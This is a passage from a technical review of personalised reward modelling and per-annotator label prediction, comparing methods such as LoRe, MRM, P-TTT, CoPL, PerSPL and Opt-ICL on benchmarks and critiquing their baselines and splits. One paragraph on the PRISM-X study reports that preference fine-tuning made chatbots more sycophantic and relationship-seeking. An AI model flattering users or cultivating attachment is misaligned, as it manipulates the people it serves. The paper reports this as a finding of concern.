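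### Many people or many labels each?

The shared rewards have to come from people who disagree, and training needs to track which person gave each label. Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary reward model, trained without knowing who was judging, and refitted its last layer to ten of a new person's pairs. It predicted that person's choices no better than before. Refitting the last layer can only reweight features the model already represents, and training on pooled labels does little to make it represent a feature that half of the people like and half dislike, because their preferences cancel out.

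Barreto and colleagues also derived a bound on how far a model's average loss on its training data can be from its average loss over the whole population. Let m be the number of people, n the number of labels from each, V_within the variance of the loss within one person's labels, and V_between the variance of the average loss between people. With the loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

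(1 ÷ 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within ÷ n + V_between))], where g = ln(2 ÷ δ)

Adding people shrinks every term in the bound, while adding labels from the same people shrinks only the V_within term. The table applies the bound to a budget of 3,000 labels, with δ at 5% and invented variances of 0.04 within people and 0.01 between them.

| People | Labels from each | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 0.106 |
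| 100 | 30 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.014 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.012 |

With 100 people, unlimited labels from each would only reduce the gap from 0.044 to 0.042. Barreto and colleagues conclude that the ideal is one label from each of as many people as possible, though they accept that this may not be practical. But the bound concerns only how well the training data represent the population, and a model needs at least two labels from the same person to learn which preferences go together. In this example, three labels each already give most of the benefit.

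They claim that about 30 pairs from a new person are enough to replace a generic reward model with a personal one. Their evidence comes from 500 simulated people, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. With only ten pairs, a model with 32 learned features was right about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten pairs in a prompt, did no better than chance, which is less surprising given that the simulated preferences were for features like the number of adverbs.

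These simulated people never make mistakes when labeling. If real people make mistakes 15% of the time, 30 error-free pairs are equivalent to about 60 pairs labeled by real people. Real tastes may also need more than 13 likes and dislikes to describe.

### Learning where to start

The small example suggests that fitting weights from scratch on four pairs can go badly wrong. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which instead learns a starting point from which a short adjustment works well for most people. MRM is an example of meta-learning, in which training includes the adaptation step itself.

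For each person in the training data, MRM sets aside 10% of the labels as a support set. It begins with shared starting weights w₀ and takes one gradient step on the support set:

w_i = w₀ − α × (gradient of the loss on person i's support set)

It then measures the loss of w_i on the person's other labels and adjusts both w₀ and the shared rewards to reduce that loss. Repeating this over many people produces starting weights that one step can improve. The adjustment depends more on people who are still hard to predict after that step. For a new person, the method takes the same step from w₀ but leaves w₀ and the shared rewards fixed.

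On PRISM, MRM predicted 64.9% of new people's choices correctly. Accuracy fell to 63.1% without the rehearsal, to 63.8% with a small neural network in place of the weighted sum, and to 64.5% without the extra emphasis on people who were hard to predict. Using more than two shared rewards made no noticeable difference.

For the least predictable tenth of new people, accuracy was only 37.9%. This figure is hard to interpret because selecting people by their test results also selects those whose results were low partly by chance. If everyone had ten test pairs and a true accuracy of 65%, the bottom tenth would average about 37% by chance alone.

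It's also unclear how much MRM adapts to individual people. On PRISM, it takes a single step with a learning rate of 0.001, which hardly changes the weights unless the shared rewards take very large values. None of the three ablations removes this step. Cai and colleagues found that accuracy rises with more support pairs, but when *PerSPL* tested MRM on simulated people, MRM's accuracy was 64.7% with either ten or 50 pairs from each new person. Some of MRM's advantage may come from a better shared model.

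### One update per pair

P-TTT, the method of Wang and colleagues that avoids backpropagation for each new person, also prepares on other people's labels and then makes a quick adjustment. It changes a weight matrix W inside the language model once for every support pair:

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal activations at the end of the chosen and the rejected text, η is a step size, and v is a direction that the model associates with high reward. In the simplest case of a single adapted layer, the reward of a new text with activation k then changes in proportion to

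the sum over pairs of (k⁺ − k⁻) · k

The new text's reward goes up if it resembles the texts this person chose more than it resembles the ones they rejected. Swapping all the labels exactly reverses this change in reward. When Wang and colleagues swapped the labels, 78% of P-TTT's correct predictions changed, compared with 14% for models given the pairs as context.

The next table gives accuracy with four support pairs and a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters.

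| Benchmark | Content-only baseline | Pairs as context | MRM | P-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 49.9% | 53.3% | 69.6% | 75.4% |
| UF-P-4 | 58.4% | 60.5% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
| PersonalLLM | 48.8% | 51.1% | 58.2% | 61.3% |

For comparison, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a whole reward model on each person's four pairs, with three optimisation steps. This took six to ten times as long as P-TTT. They don't report the fine-tuned models' accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether P-TTT predicts better than per-person fine-tuning.

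### Borrowing from people with similar judgements

Collaborative filtering, the approach behind many shopping and film recommendations, predicts a person's choices from those of people who have chosen similarly. The usual difficulty is that people must have labelled some of the same items. In *CoPL*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 people who each labelled 8 or 16 of 25,993 pairs. Two randomly chosen people with eight labels each would have about a 1 in 400 chance of having labelled the same pair.

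CoPL gets around this by following longer chains of shared responses. It builds a graph in which every person and every response is a point, and a line marked "preferred" or "rejected" joins a person to each response they judged. In each round, CoPL updates every point's embedding from those of its neighbours, using separate matrices for the two kinds of line. After a few rounds, Ann's labels can affect Carl's embedding because Ann and Ben both judged one response, and Ben and Carl both judged another.

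This worked well for filling in the table. The graph model predicted 85% of missing choices with two types of people and 90% with four, when it had already seen the people and the responses separately. But it can't make predictions about a new text, because a new text has no lines in the graph. Choi and colleagues therefore use each person's embedding to pick one of eight LoRA adapters in a reward model that reads the text. On new texts, accuracy was 64% with two types and 63% with four, so it is evidently easier to learn whose judgements are similar than to predict those judgements on new texts.

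For a new person, CoPL looks for existing people who preferred some of the same responses and averages their embeddings. Person u gets a weight proportional to

exp(γ_u ÷ κ), where γ_u = the sum of log σ(s_u(chosen) − s_u(rejected)) over the new person's pairs

The score s_u is the graph model's prediction for person u, and κ controls how strongly the average favours the best matches. With 16 labels from each new person and four types of people, the weighted average scored 61.6%, compared with 59.9% for a plain average of the same neighbours, 59.2% for an embedding fitted to the 16 labels, and 55.7% for the content-only baseline.

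With two types, the model beat that baseline by only about one percentage point, 63.9% to 62.8%. The gap was small because the baseline did well on pairs where the two types agreed. For people in the training data, it was right on 75% of those pairs, but on only 50% of the pairs where the types disagreed. A model that has learned nothing about individuals can therefore have respectable overall accuracy if people agree on most of the test pairs.

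### Letting the model add labels

A model that correctly predicts 85% or 90% of missing choices could fill in the table and provide far more training data. When Choi and colleagues tried this, the reward model's accuracy fell slightly, from 63.8% to 62.8% with two types of people and from 62.6% to 62.3% with four. They also trained separate reward models for 10 people of each type on these predicted labels, or pseudo-labels. Those models' accuracy was 58.1% and 55.3%, both below the content-only baseline.

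*PerSPL* is more selective. It has a large pool of single responses with no labels for the person. After training on real pairs, it uses the person's chosen and rejected responses to fit a curve that converts a response's score into the probability that the person would choose it. It then labels responses from the pool as positive if their probability is above a threshold, such as 80%, and negative if it is below 20%, and leaves out the rest. Finally, it trains a new model on the real and added labels and repeats the process.

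The curve relies on the centring that makes PerSPL's scores comparable between prompts. Without centring, adding pseudo-labels lowered accuracy for people in the training data by 2.9 to 6.5 points across four settings, whereas with centring it raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

For new people the benefit was smaller. On Reddit TLDR, where the labels come from real people, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 70.1% when each training person had given 100 labels, and from 69.6% to 70.3% when each had given 150. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs. On HelpSteer2, where the people are simulated, PerSPL's accuracy rose from 65.5% with ten support pairs to 66.0% with 50.

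The method also stayed ahead of MRM when the researchers corrupted the training labels. Its lead was largest, at 6.7 points, when they flipped half the labels. But flipping half the labels makes them random, so the method can't have gained that lead by learning from them.

### Why simulated people suit these methods

Most of the larger gains come from simulated people. In UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, each person belongs to one of two or four types, and each type always prefers the response with the higher rating on one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. Each person is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models in PersonalLLM and of five human ratings in HelpSteer2.

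These constructions match the low-rank model exactly. A PersonalLLM user's reward is a weighted sum of ten shared rewards, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, which is also how LoRe describes a person. In the "very diverse" setting, almost all of a user's weight falls on a single reward model, so there are in effect ten kinds of user. Four well-chosen yes-or-no answers could in principle tell ten kinds apart, and each new user gives nine answers. When there are only two types of user, one pair on which they disagree is enough to tell them apart.

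Judging the texts remains difficult in such a benchmark. Choi and colleagues trained one reward model per type, using all the labels and knowing who belonged to which type. These models were right only 64.5% of the time with two types and 61.5% with four.

Accuracy also depends heavily on how researchers pick the pairs. On PersonalLLM, Bose and colleagues pair the response a user would score highest out of eight with the one they would score lowest, and their content-only baseline gets 86%. Wang and colleagues' baseline gets 49% on a dataset of the same name, but with different pairs and a much smaller model.

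The table collects results on new people, with the number of pairs each method received from them.

| Data | Whose choices | Method | Support pairs | Content-only baseline | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | mixtures of ten reward models | LoRe | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | mixtures of five ratings | PerSPL | 10 | 63.2% | 71.2% |
| UF-P-4 | four types | CoPL | 16 | 55.7% | 61.6% |
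| Chatbot Arena | 19 real people | PerSPL | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| PRISM | about 640 real people | MRM | half of a person's conversations | 64.2% | 64.9% |

Gains were six to eight points on simulated people but three points or less on real ones. Even the HelpSteer2 figure overstates the benefit, because an existing reward model scored 67.4% there without further training, four points above the baseline. The Chatbot Arena result comes from 571 test comparisons by 38 people, 19 of them new, and the average for the new people varied by 2.4 points between runs.

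Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten published reward models in place of people, because each had learned from real preferences. They held out one reward model at a time and adapted their method to it with 50 pairs. The method matched or beat the baselines in most cases. But a reward model trained on pooled labels averages many people's preferences, and it is probably more consistent than any one person.

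### The same forty people in three papers

Reddit TLDR is the best dataset for checking these methods on real choices, because three papers use it in nearly the same way. It records which of two summaries of a Reddit post a worker preferred. Forty workers each labelled thousands of pairs. The researchers train on 100 labels from each of 20 workers, adapt to the other 20 with 50 labels each, and test on the rest. These are the accuracies for the new workers.

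| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | *PerSPL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 57.3% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
| Content-only baseline | 60.0% | 67.8% | 64.3% |
| LoRe | 66.2% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| MRM | – | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| PerSPL | – | – | 70.1% |

The personalised methods score within a few points of each other, but the baseline ranges from 60% to 68%. LoRe leads the baseline by 6.2 points in its own paper, 0.8 in Cai and colleagues' and 4.1 in PerSPL's. PerSPL leads its own baseline by 5.8 points but would lead Cai and colleagues' by only 2.3. Comparing results across these two papers is reasonably fair, because the same reward model, used without further training, scored 64.5% in one and 64.6% in the other. The content-only baseline in PerSPL's experiments also varied by almost four points between runs. Probably about half of the apparent benefit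 of personalisation on this dataset comes from baselines that could have been trained better.

MRM's own lead in the table is 1.2 points. Cai and colleagues' headline results are higher, at 69.6%, because MRM there uses embeddings from a newer reward model than most of the baselines seem to have used.

Results on PRISM conflict more sharply. Bose and colleagues report that LoRe scored 71.0% on new participants with fewer than four examples from each, ten points above their baseline. Cai and colleagues ran LoRe on almost the same set of participants and got 63.1%, a point below their baseline. The untrained reward model's scores differed by only about two points between the two papers, so different data preparation is unlikely to explain LoRe's eight-point gap. In Cai and colleagues' later comparison, no earlier personalised method clearly beat the content-only model, which scored 64.2%. The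 best of them, a fine-tuned version of SynthesizeMe, scored 64.5%.

Methods that turn a person's pairs into an embedding, instead of fitting weights to them, have also had mixed results. In variational preference learning, an encoder maps the pairs to a probability distribution over embeddings. Bose and colleagues found that the encoder's output hardly changed as they added support pairs. On Reddit TLDR, variational preference learning beat the content-only baseline by two points in their experiments but trailed it by seven in PerSPL's, where it ran on a much older language model.

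### Asking the same people two years later

All of these tests ask a model to predict choices that people have already made. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues checked whether people prefer a chatbot adapted to them. They went back to the participants in PRISM two years after the original study, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each of them compared four models without knowing which was which:

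- Llama 3.1 8B as released by Meta, with no PRISM data.
- The same model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM preferences together.
- The same model fine-tuned on those preferences with a learned vector for each participant.
- A Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters whose prompt described the participant, either by demographics alone or with a profile that GPT-4o had written from the participant's survey answers, conversations and ratings.

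Both fine-tuned models learned from pairs by direct preference optimisation, the form of loss that Chen and colleagues used to contrast annotators. For the personalised model, the total loss was

α × (loss with the participant's own vector) + (1 − α) × (loss with a generic vector)

The second part keeps the model useful for people it has no vector for. The participant's vector takes up the space of ten tokens.

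Participants held conversations about anything they liked, something related to their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. The last subject was new, and the other three repeated the original study. For each subject, they wrote an opening message, saw replies from four models side by side, and picked the one they preferred and the one that felt most personal. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for each. The study produced 8,473 conversations and more than 67,000 judgements.

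People significantly preferred the personalised fine-tuned model to both the original model and the prompted one, although prompting used 38 times as many tokens when generating replies. But the personalised model was only marginally better than the one fine-tuned on everybody's pooled preferences, so most of the benefit came from learning what PRISM participants liked in general.

This may be partly because each person had provided only about six conversations, and some of their preferences may have changed in two years. Kirk and colleagues also point out that a pooled model can adapt to people indirectly. Different people ask different questions, so a model that learns which kind of answer suits each kind of question already reflects some of the differences between them.

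Fine-tuning also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants preferred these traits in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues worry about their long-term effects. A person's choice between two replies records what they liked at that moment, so a method that predicts such choices perfectly would learn to flatter people who enjoy it.

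The researchers then repeated the whole experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant from that person's PRISM profile. The simulated participants ranked the models in broadly the same order as the real ones did, but the simulation predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own consistency would allow. Compared with the real participants, the simulated ones also raised different subjects, resembled one another much more, and were more influenced by where a reply appeared on the screen.

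A simulation can easily rank models correctly while predicting individuals' choices poorly. Suppose 60% of people prefer model X to model Y, and a simulator picks X 60% of the time regardless of whom it is simulating. It will correctly find that X is more popular, but it will match people's choices only 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Such simulated users would be almost useless for testing a method meant to tell people apart.

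## Which methods did best when tested on the same annotators?

Most of the results so far come from different people judging different items, so scores for different methods are rarely comparable. The closest thing to a common test is the LeWiDi-2025 competition, where every team had the same training labels and predicted the same people's labels on the same new items. The Par and VariErr NLI datasets each have four annotators with hundreds of training labels per person, while MultiPICo and CSC each have hundreds of annotators with far fewer labels per person.

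Leonardelli and colleagues, who organised the competition, point out that every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore tested predictions for new items but not for new people.

### How the competition measured errors

For Par and CSC, the error is the average distance between the predicted and actual scores, divided by the range of the scale (10 points for Par and 5 for CSC). The four annotators gave the alien pair −1, −3, 5 and 4. A system that predicted 0, −3, 5 and 1 would miss by 1, 0, 0 and 3 points, which averages to 1 point, so its error would be 0.10.

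For MultiPICo, the error is the share of wrong labels. In VariErr NLI, annotators could choose more than one label, so the organisers treat each annotation as three yes-or-no answers, one each for entailment, neutral and contradiction. The error is the share of these answers that are wrong. If an annotator chose only "neutral" and the system predicts only "entailment", two of the three answers are wrong, so the error is 0.67 rather than 1. When every annotation has one label, an error of 0.27 means that about 40% of the predicted labels were wrong.

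The organisers average the errors within each item before averaging over items. MultiPICo items have between two and 21 annotators, so a label on a two-annotator item counts about ten times as much as a label on a 21-annotator item.

The organisers ranked the teams by comparing their errors item by item with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one system's errors are consistently smaller than another's. Teams that didn't differ significantly from the best one in their group shared its rank. The team with the lowest average rank across the four datasets won overall.

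Nine teams predicted individual labels, and the table below shows five of them. Opt-ICL is Sorensen and Choi's system, and DeMeVa is the team of Ignatev and colleagues. *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025* (Nguyen and Dang, 2025) and *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describe two more of the five. McMaster's entry added annotators' demographics to RoBERTa, a small model that encodes text but doesn't generate it.

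| Entry | Method | CSC | MultiPICo | Par | VariErr NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | fine-tuned model with the person's examples in the prompt | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | ten examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | small model fine-tuned on everyone's labels | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| McMaster | small model fine-tuned with demographics | 0.213 | 0.311 | 0.199 | 0.343 |
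| BoN Appetit | prompt only, no training on the labels | 0.231 | 0.414 | 0.228 | 0.272 |
| Baseline | each person's most frequent label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

Opt-ICL came first overall and on both large datasets, but twinhter won by a wide margin on both datasets with only four annotators. On Par, twinhter missed the annotator's score by 0.8 points on average and Opt-ICL by 1.2. On VariErr NLI, their errors correspond to roughly 81% correct labels for twinhter and 60% for Opt-ICL.

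MultiPICo was the hardest dataset to make progress on. Only Opt-ICL did significantly better than the baseline of always predicting each person's most frequent label, getting about 71% of labels right compared with 68%. Par's baseline is much easier to beat. It does no better than random guessing, which scored 0.367, probably because a person's most frequent score often lies near one end of the scale.

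Ruiz and colleagues' BoN Appetit tied with Opt-ICL on VariErr NLI without any training on the competition's labels. They prompted Qwen3-32B ten times for each item and took the most common answer for each annotator. A capable model can evidently do well on this dataset without learning much about the four annotators, so a good score doesn't necessarily show that a method has learned how they differ. On the Par dataset, where people use the scale in very different ways, the same approach had nearly twice Opt-ICL's error.

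*NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2025) compared five ways of telling a model who is judging, all under the same training setup: an identification token, a token for the person's demographics, a token based on the texts the person had given a certain label, and two combinations of these. None of the five beat the most-frequent-label baseline on the test items of CSC, MultiPICo or VariErr NLI. The combination of the demographic and label-based tokens made the fewest errors of the five on MultiPICo's development items but the most on its test items, so the experiment doesn't establish which signal is best.

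### How Opt-ICL learns to use examples

Opt-ICL trains Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model, in two stages. The first stage uses more than 40 other datasets in which people's answers vary or chance plays a part. Each training text contains a task description followed by a randomly ordered series of items with their answers. The loss covers only the answers.

The second stage uses the same format with the competition's own training data. All the ratings in one training text come from the same annotator. When the model predicts the tenth rating, the first nine are in its context, so it can lower its loss by learning how a person's earlier ratings predict the next one. Like MRM, Opt-ICL is trained to adapt to individual people, but it adapts using the labels in its context, without a gradient step.

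To predict a label, the system fills the prompt with randomly chosen training ratings from that annotator, up to 3,000 tokens, and adds the new item at the end. It then calculates the probability of every permitted answer. It submits the most probable answer for MultiPICo and the median of the distribution for the two rating scales, since the median gives the smallest expected distance if the probabilities are right.

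Opt-ICL combines few-shot prompting with a shared model. This combination worked better than the smaller shared models on the two large datasets, but Opt-ICL's win doesn't show which of the two methods is better.

### Why twinhter came first on the four-person datasets

twinhter's model is much simpler. Nguyen and Dang used MiniLM, a compact relative of BERT, for three of the datasets and a multilingual version of BERT for MultiPICo. They turned every label into a separate training example consisting of a text and its annotator. The model encodes the text, adds a list of numbers for the annotator's age, gender and other details, and predicts the label. In VariErr NLI, no two of the four annotators share the same details, so these identify a person as well as a name would.

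Its large lead probably comes from the annotators' explanations. Par and VariErr NLI include a short explanation for each label, and Nguyen and Dang append it to the text being judged. For example, Annotator 1 in Par gave a pair of questions a score of −5 and explained that one asks about everyday heroes and the other about life under Nazi rule. A model that reads this explanation can easily guess that the score is very low. But the annotator wrote the explanation to justify the score, so it wouldn't exist for an item they hadn't judged yet.

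Nguyen and Dang don't explicitly state that their model received explanations for the test items, and they didn't test a version without them. But they describe a single input format for these datasets, and a model trained with explanations would probably have done badly without them at test time. On CSC and MultiPICo, which have no explanations, twinhter's errors were close to the baseline's.

The result from their simplest comparison model also suggests that the explanations helped. The model used the same input but represented it only by weighted word counts, and its error on VariErr NLI was 0.24, lower than Opt-ICL's 0.270. Word counts reveal very little about whether one sentence follows from another, but an explanation may contain a phrase like "doesn't mention", which makes "neutral" a good guess.

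*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) reports 199 explanations for the 199 test labels in the competition's release of VariErr NLI, so the explanations were part of the data. But the organisers released the complete test data after the competition, so the count doesn't show what the teams had received before then.

twinhter's score would also be remarkable for a small model without such help. When 16 people judged entailment twice in the retest described earlier, they repeated only 72.6% of their answers after two weeks. If the changes were random slips, a model could exceed that rate, but 81% would be close to the most it could achieve.

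 twinhter's first places are therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning a small model beats prompting a large one.

Another high score on VariErr NLI should be read with similar caution. Sarumi and colleagues trained a classifier that takes the annotator's identity into account and a second model that generates explanations in the annotator's style. They report a macro-F1 score of 93.9, compared with 70.5 for their earlier classifier, and credit the explanations for the improvement. But in the better of their two designs, they froze the classifier while training the explanation model, so learning to explain can't have changed the classifier's predictions. The earlier classifier was also a weak comparison, since its error in the competition's test was no lower than the baseline's.

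### What each part of Opt-ICL contributes

Sorensen and Choi removed parts of their system one at a time and measured the errors again.

| Version | CSC | MultiPICo | Par | VariErr NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Only one example in the prompt | 0.185 | 0.305 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No fine-tuning on the dataset | 0.191 | 0.316 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| No training on the 40 other datasets | 0.157 | 0.303 | 0.120 | 0.247 |
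| Neither kind of training | 0.192 | 0.336 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
| No demographics | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| Larger model (27B), neither kind of training | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.120 | 0.246 |

Cutting the prompt to a single example significantly increased the error on all four datasets. The increase roughly shows how much the system gains from knowing the person. It was about one point on Par's scale from −5 to 5, about 0.15 points on CSC's scale from 1 to 6, and only 1.6 labels in 100 on MultiPICo. Even with one example, the system made fewer errors on MultiPICo than the baseline, so part of its advantage there comes from judging irony better in general.

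Fine-tuning on the dataset mattered as much as the examples did on CSC, and more than they did on MultiPICo. Without fine-tuning, the error on MultiPICo was 0.316, the same as always predicting the most frequent label. Using a model more than twice as large didn't make up for the lack of fine-tuning on either dataset.

On the four-person datasets, fine-tuning made no significant difference, but these tests have only 50 items each and could easily miss a modest effect. On VariErr NLI, the version without any training had the lowest error, equivalent to about 64% correct labels. Chen and colleagues' separate adapters for a smaller model reached about the same accuracy on a different set of test items.

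The lack of improvement may also be due to how few updates the model received. Sorensen and Choi divided Par's 1,600 ratings into 80 training texts of 20 ratings each. With the batch settings in their appendix, one pass through these texts updates the model's weights about five times, compared with about 32 times for MultiPICo and 55 for CSC. Chen and colleagues made 80 to 95 updates for every annotator. Sorensen and Choi used the same settings for all four datasets and acknowledge that further tuning might improve results on the small ones.

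The appendix also gives a maximum length of 1,024 tokens for the fine-tuning texts. Each annotator in MultiPICo has one text, so this limit leaves room for about six of the person's 120 labels. If training cut off longer texts, fine-tuning helped on this dataset mostly by using a few labels from each of 506 people, and very little by learning about any one person in detail.

Par offers a small test of whether a person's labels are more useful for fine-tuning or as examples in the prompt. By an oversight, it was the only dataset whose prompts included the annotator's identification number, so the model could have learned during fine-tuning how each of the four annotators scores and used that knowledge without needing examples. Yet its error rose from 0.119 to 0.216 when the prompt contained only one example. Sorensen and Choi conclude that the model makes better use of examples in the prompt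 than of what it learned in training. But after so few updates, it may not have learned much about the four annotators.

Fine-tuning also looks less important when Opt-ICL is compared with a stronger prompted model. On both large datasets, Ignatev and colleagues' GPT-4o entry did better than the version of Opt-ICL without dataset fine-tuning, and only slightly worse than the full system. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models might do better with the same prompts.

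### How many labels did each method receive?

The competition gave every team the same labels, but the methods used different numbers of them. The next table compares the number of examples in the prompts with the number of labels from the same person available for training. It includes the comparisons by Chen and colleagues and by Chung and colleagues.

| Study | Dataset | Labels in the prompt | Labels available for training | Share in the prompt |
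|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorensen and Choi | CSC | 29 | 29 | 97% |
| Sorensen and Choi | MultiPICo | 16 | 120 | 13% |
| Sorensen and Choi | Par | 35 | 400 | 9% |
| Sorensen and Choi | VariErr NLI | 29 | 361 | 8% |
| Ignatev and colleagues | Par | 10 | 400 | 2.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Par and VariErr NLI | 50 | 251–300 | 17–20% |
| Chung and colleagues | LiteraryTaste | 5 | 90 | 6% |

CSC is the only row where the prompts contained nearly everything known about a person's judgements. In the other rows, a fine-tuned model could learn from at least five times as many labels as a prompted one, so if fine-tuning does better there, the extra labels may be the reason.

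How much the extra labels help probably depends on the method. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and compared the annotators within each dataset. The algorithms were better at predicting annotators who tended to agree with others, but not significantly better at predicting those who had given more labels. The researchers take this as evidence that people who share little data won't get worse predictions.

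That conclusion is stronger than a nonsignificant result can support. It also applies mainly to methods such as matrix factorisation, which can use other people's labels to compensate when a person has few of their own. The study included no prompted language models and no models fine-tuned for one person. Those methods learn only from the person's own labels, so having few of them can hurt performance more.

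### Could the whole row fit in the prompt?

Opt-ICL's prompts for Par average 2,717 tokens and contain 35 examples, or about 78 tokens per example. At that rate, all 400 of an annotator's training labels would take about 31,000 tokens. The same calculation gives about 34,000 tokens for a VariErr NLI annotator and 19,000 for a MultiPICo annotator. In LiteraryTaste, 90 pairs of 150-word passages come to 27,000 words, or roughly 36,000 tokens.

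None of these is too long for a current model. Even the Gemma model in Opt-ICL accepts up to 128,000 tokens, so the 3,000-token limit was meant to save computation. Predicting the MultiPICo test labels took 23.5 hours on one processor because the system read a full prompt for each of 18,693 labels. Those prompts total about 48 million tokens, and with whole rows they would total about 360 million.

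Most of that reading is repetition, since the examples can stay the same for every item a person is asked about. Prompt caching stores the model's calculations for the unchanging part of a prompt, so the model would read each of the 506 rows only once. That would take about 10 million tokens, plus about 3 million for the new items. The total is roughly a quarter of what Opt-ICL read with its much shorter prompts, although the model would still have to refer back to a longer row for each prediction.

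None of the studies in the table gave a prompted model several hundred labels from one person, and Sorensen and Choi leave longer prompts to future work. More examples would show a person's general leaning more precisely and make the prompt more likely to contain an item similar to the new one. But the gains might be small. In the earlier experiments with up to 32 or 50 examples, accuracy levelled off or fluctuated without a clear trend, and a model may overlook a relevant example among 400.

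### What would a fair comparison look like?

A fair comparison would give every method the same labels from each person. On Par, researchers could give each method the same random draws of 10, 30 and 100 of an annotator's labels, and then all 400. Either every method or none should receive the explanations for those labels, and no method should receive an explanation for an item it has to predict. Any labels that researchers use to choose a prompt or decide when to stop training should count towards these totals.

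The methods should also share a base model. At a minimum, the comparison needs these versions of it:

- The base model with the person's labels in the prompt.
- The base model with an adapter trained on those labels.
- A model fine-tuned on other people's labels, with the person's labels in the prompt.
- A content-only baseline trained on the same other people's labels.

The third version is included because an adapter learns both the task and the person's preferences. If the adapter beats the plain prompted model but not the fine-tuned one, its advantage probably came from learning the task. The content-only baseline then shows how much the person's own labels add.

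Equal tuning effort is harder to define. One option is to try the same number of settings for each method, such as 20 combinations of learning rate and training length for an adapter and 20 combinations of wording and example selection for a prompt, and to choose among them using the same development labels. Otherwise one method may beat another because it was tuned more carefully rather than because it makes better use of a person's labels.

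Opt-ICL's ablations meet some of these conditions, because they change the training while keeping the base model and the choice of examples the same. But they don't include an adapter trained on one person's labels or a model given a single example without fine-tuning. Without the second, we can't tell whether fine-tuning made the model better at using a person's examples or only better at the task.

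## How does the choice of train-test split change the conclusion?

The LeWiDi competition included no new people, so a method that did well there could still be useless for predicting a newcomer's labels.

### Four ways to divide the table

Suppose Ann, Ben, Carl and Dana have each judged whether five texts are offensive.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
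| Ann | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Carl | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Dana | yes | no | no | no | yes |

An item split holds back every label for certain texts. The model might train on everybody's labels for texts 1 to 3, then predict everybody's labels for texts 4 and 5. An annotator split holds back every label from certain people, so the model might train on labels from Ann, Ben and Carl and predict all five of Dana's. If the test includes a support set, the method also receives a few of Dana's labels, say for texts 1 and 2, and predicts the other three. A random-cell split holds back individual labels scattered across people and texts, such as Ann's for text 3 and Carl's for text 5.

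| Split | Real use it imitates | What a method can use |
|---|---|---|
| By item | a fixed team of moderators receives new posts | the person's ID, past labels, profile or demographics |
| By annotator | somebody signs up and hasn't labelled anything yet | demographics or survey answers |
| By annotator, with a support set | a new user labels a few items first | the support labels, and a profile or weights based on them |
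| By random cell | a project fills the gaps in a partly labelled collection | all of these, plus other people's labels for the same text |

A model that identifies people by ID can't tailor its predictions to someone new. An ID such as "Annotator 42" is useful only after the model has trained on it together with that person's labels. Dana's ID never appears in the training data, so the model would have to train again with Dana's labels included. A few-shot prompt avoids this problem because it contains Dana's labels for texts 1 and 2. Researchers can also fit an adapter or a few weights to those two labels after the main training.

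A stricter version of the annotator split holds back texts as well as people. If every person has labelled every text, holding back a fifth of each leaves 64% of the labels for training (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% for testing (0.2 × 0.2). Researchers have to leave out the other 32%, which combine a training person with a test text or a test person with a training text.

### The same model on two splits

Orlikowski and colleagues trained one model on five datasets under both an item split and an annotator split. The datasets contain labels from 2,614 people.

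| Task | Texts | People | Labels per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets (1 to 5) | 1,993 | 261 | 48 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments (1 to 5) | 1,500 | 262 | 50 |
| Politeness of emails (1 to 5) | 3,718 | 506 | 49 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (yes, unsure, no) | 350 | 104 | 350 |
| Sentiment of tweets (1 to 5) | 14,071 | 1,481 | 41 |

The safety data are DICES-350. The paper reports 104 raters, but the split sizes in its appendix add up to 123, so the splits seem to include the 19 careless raters whom Aroyo and colleagues dropped. If so, rater IDs may look slightly more useful on this task than they are, because a rater who always gives the same answer is easy to predict.

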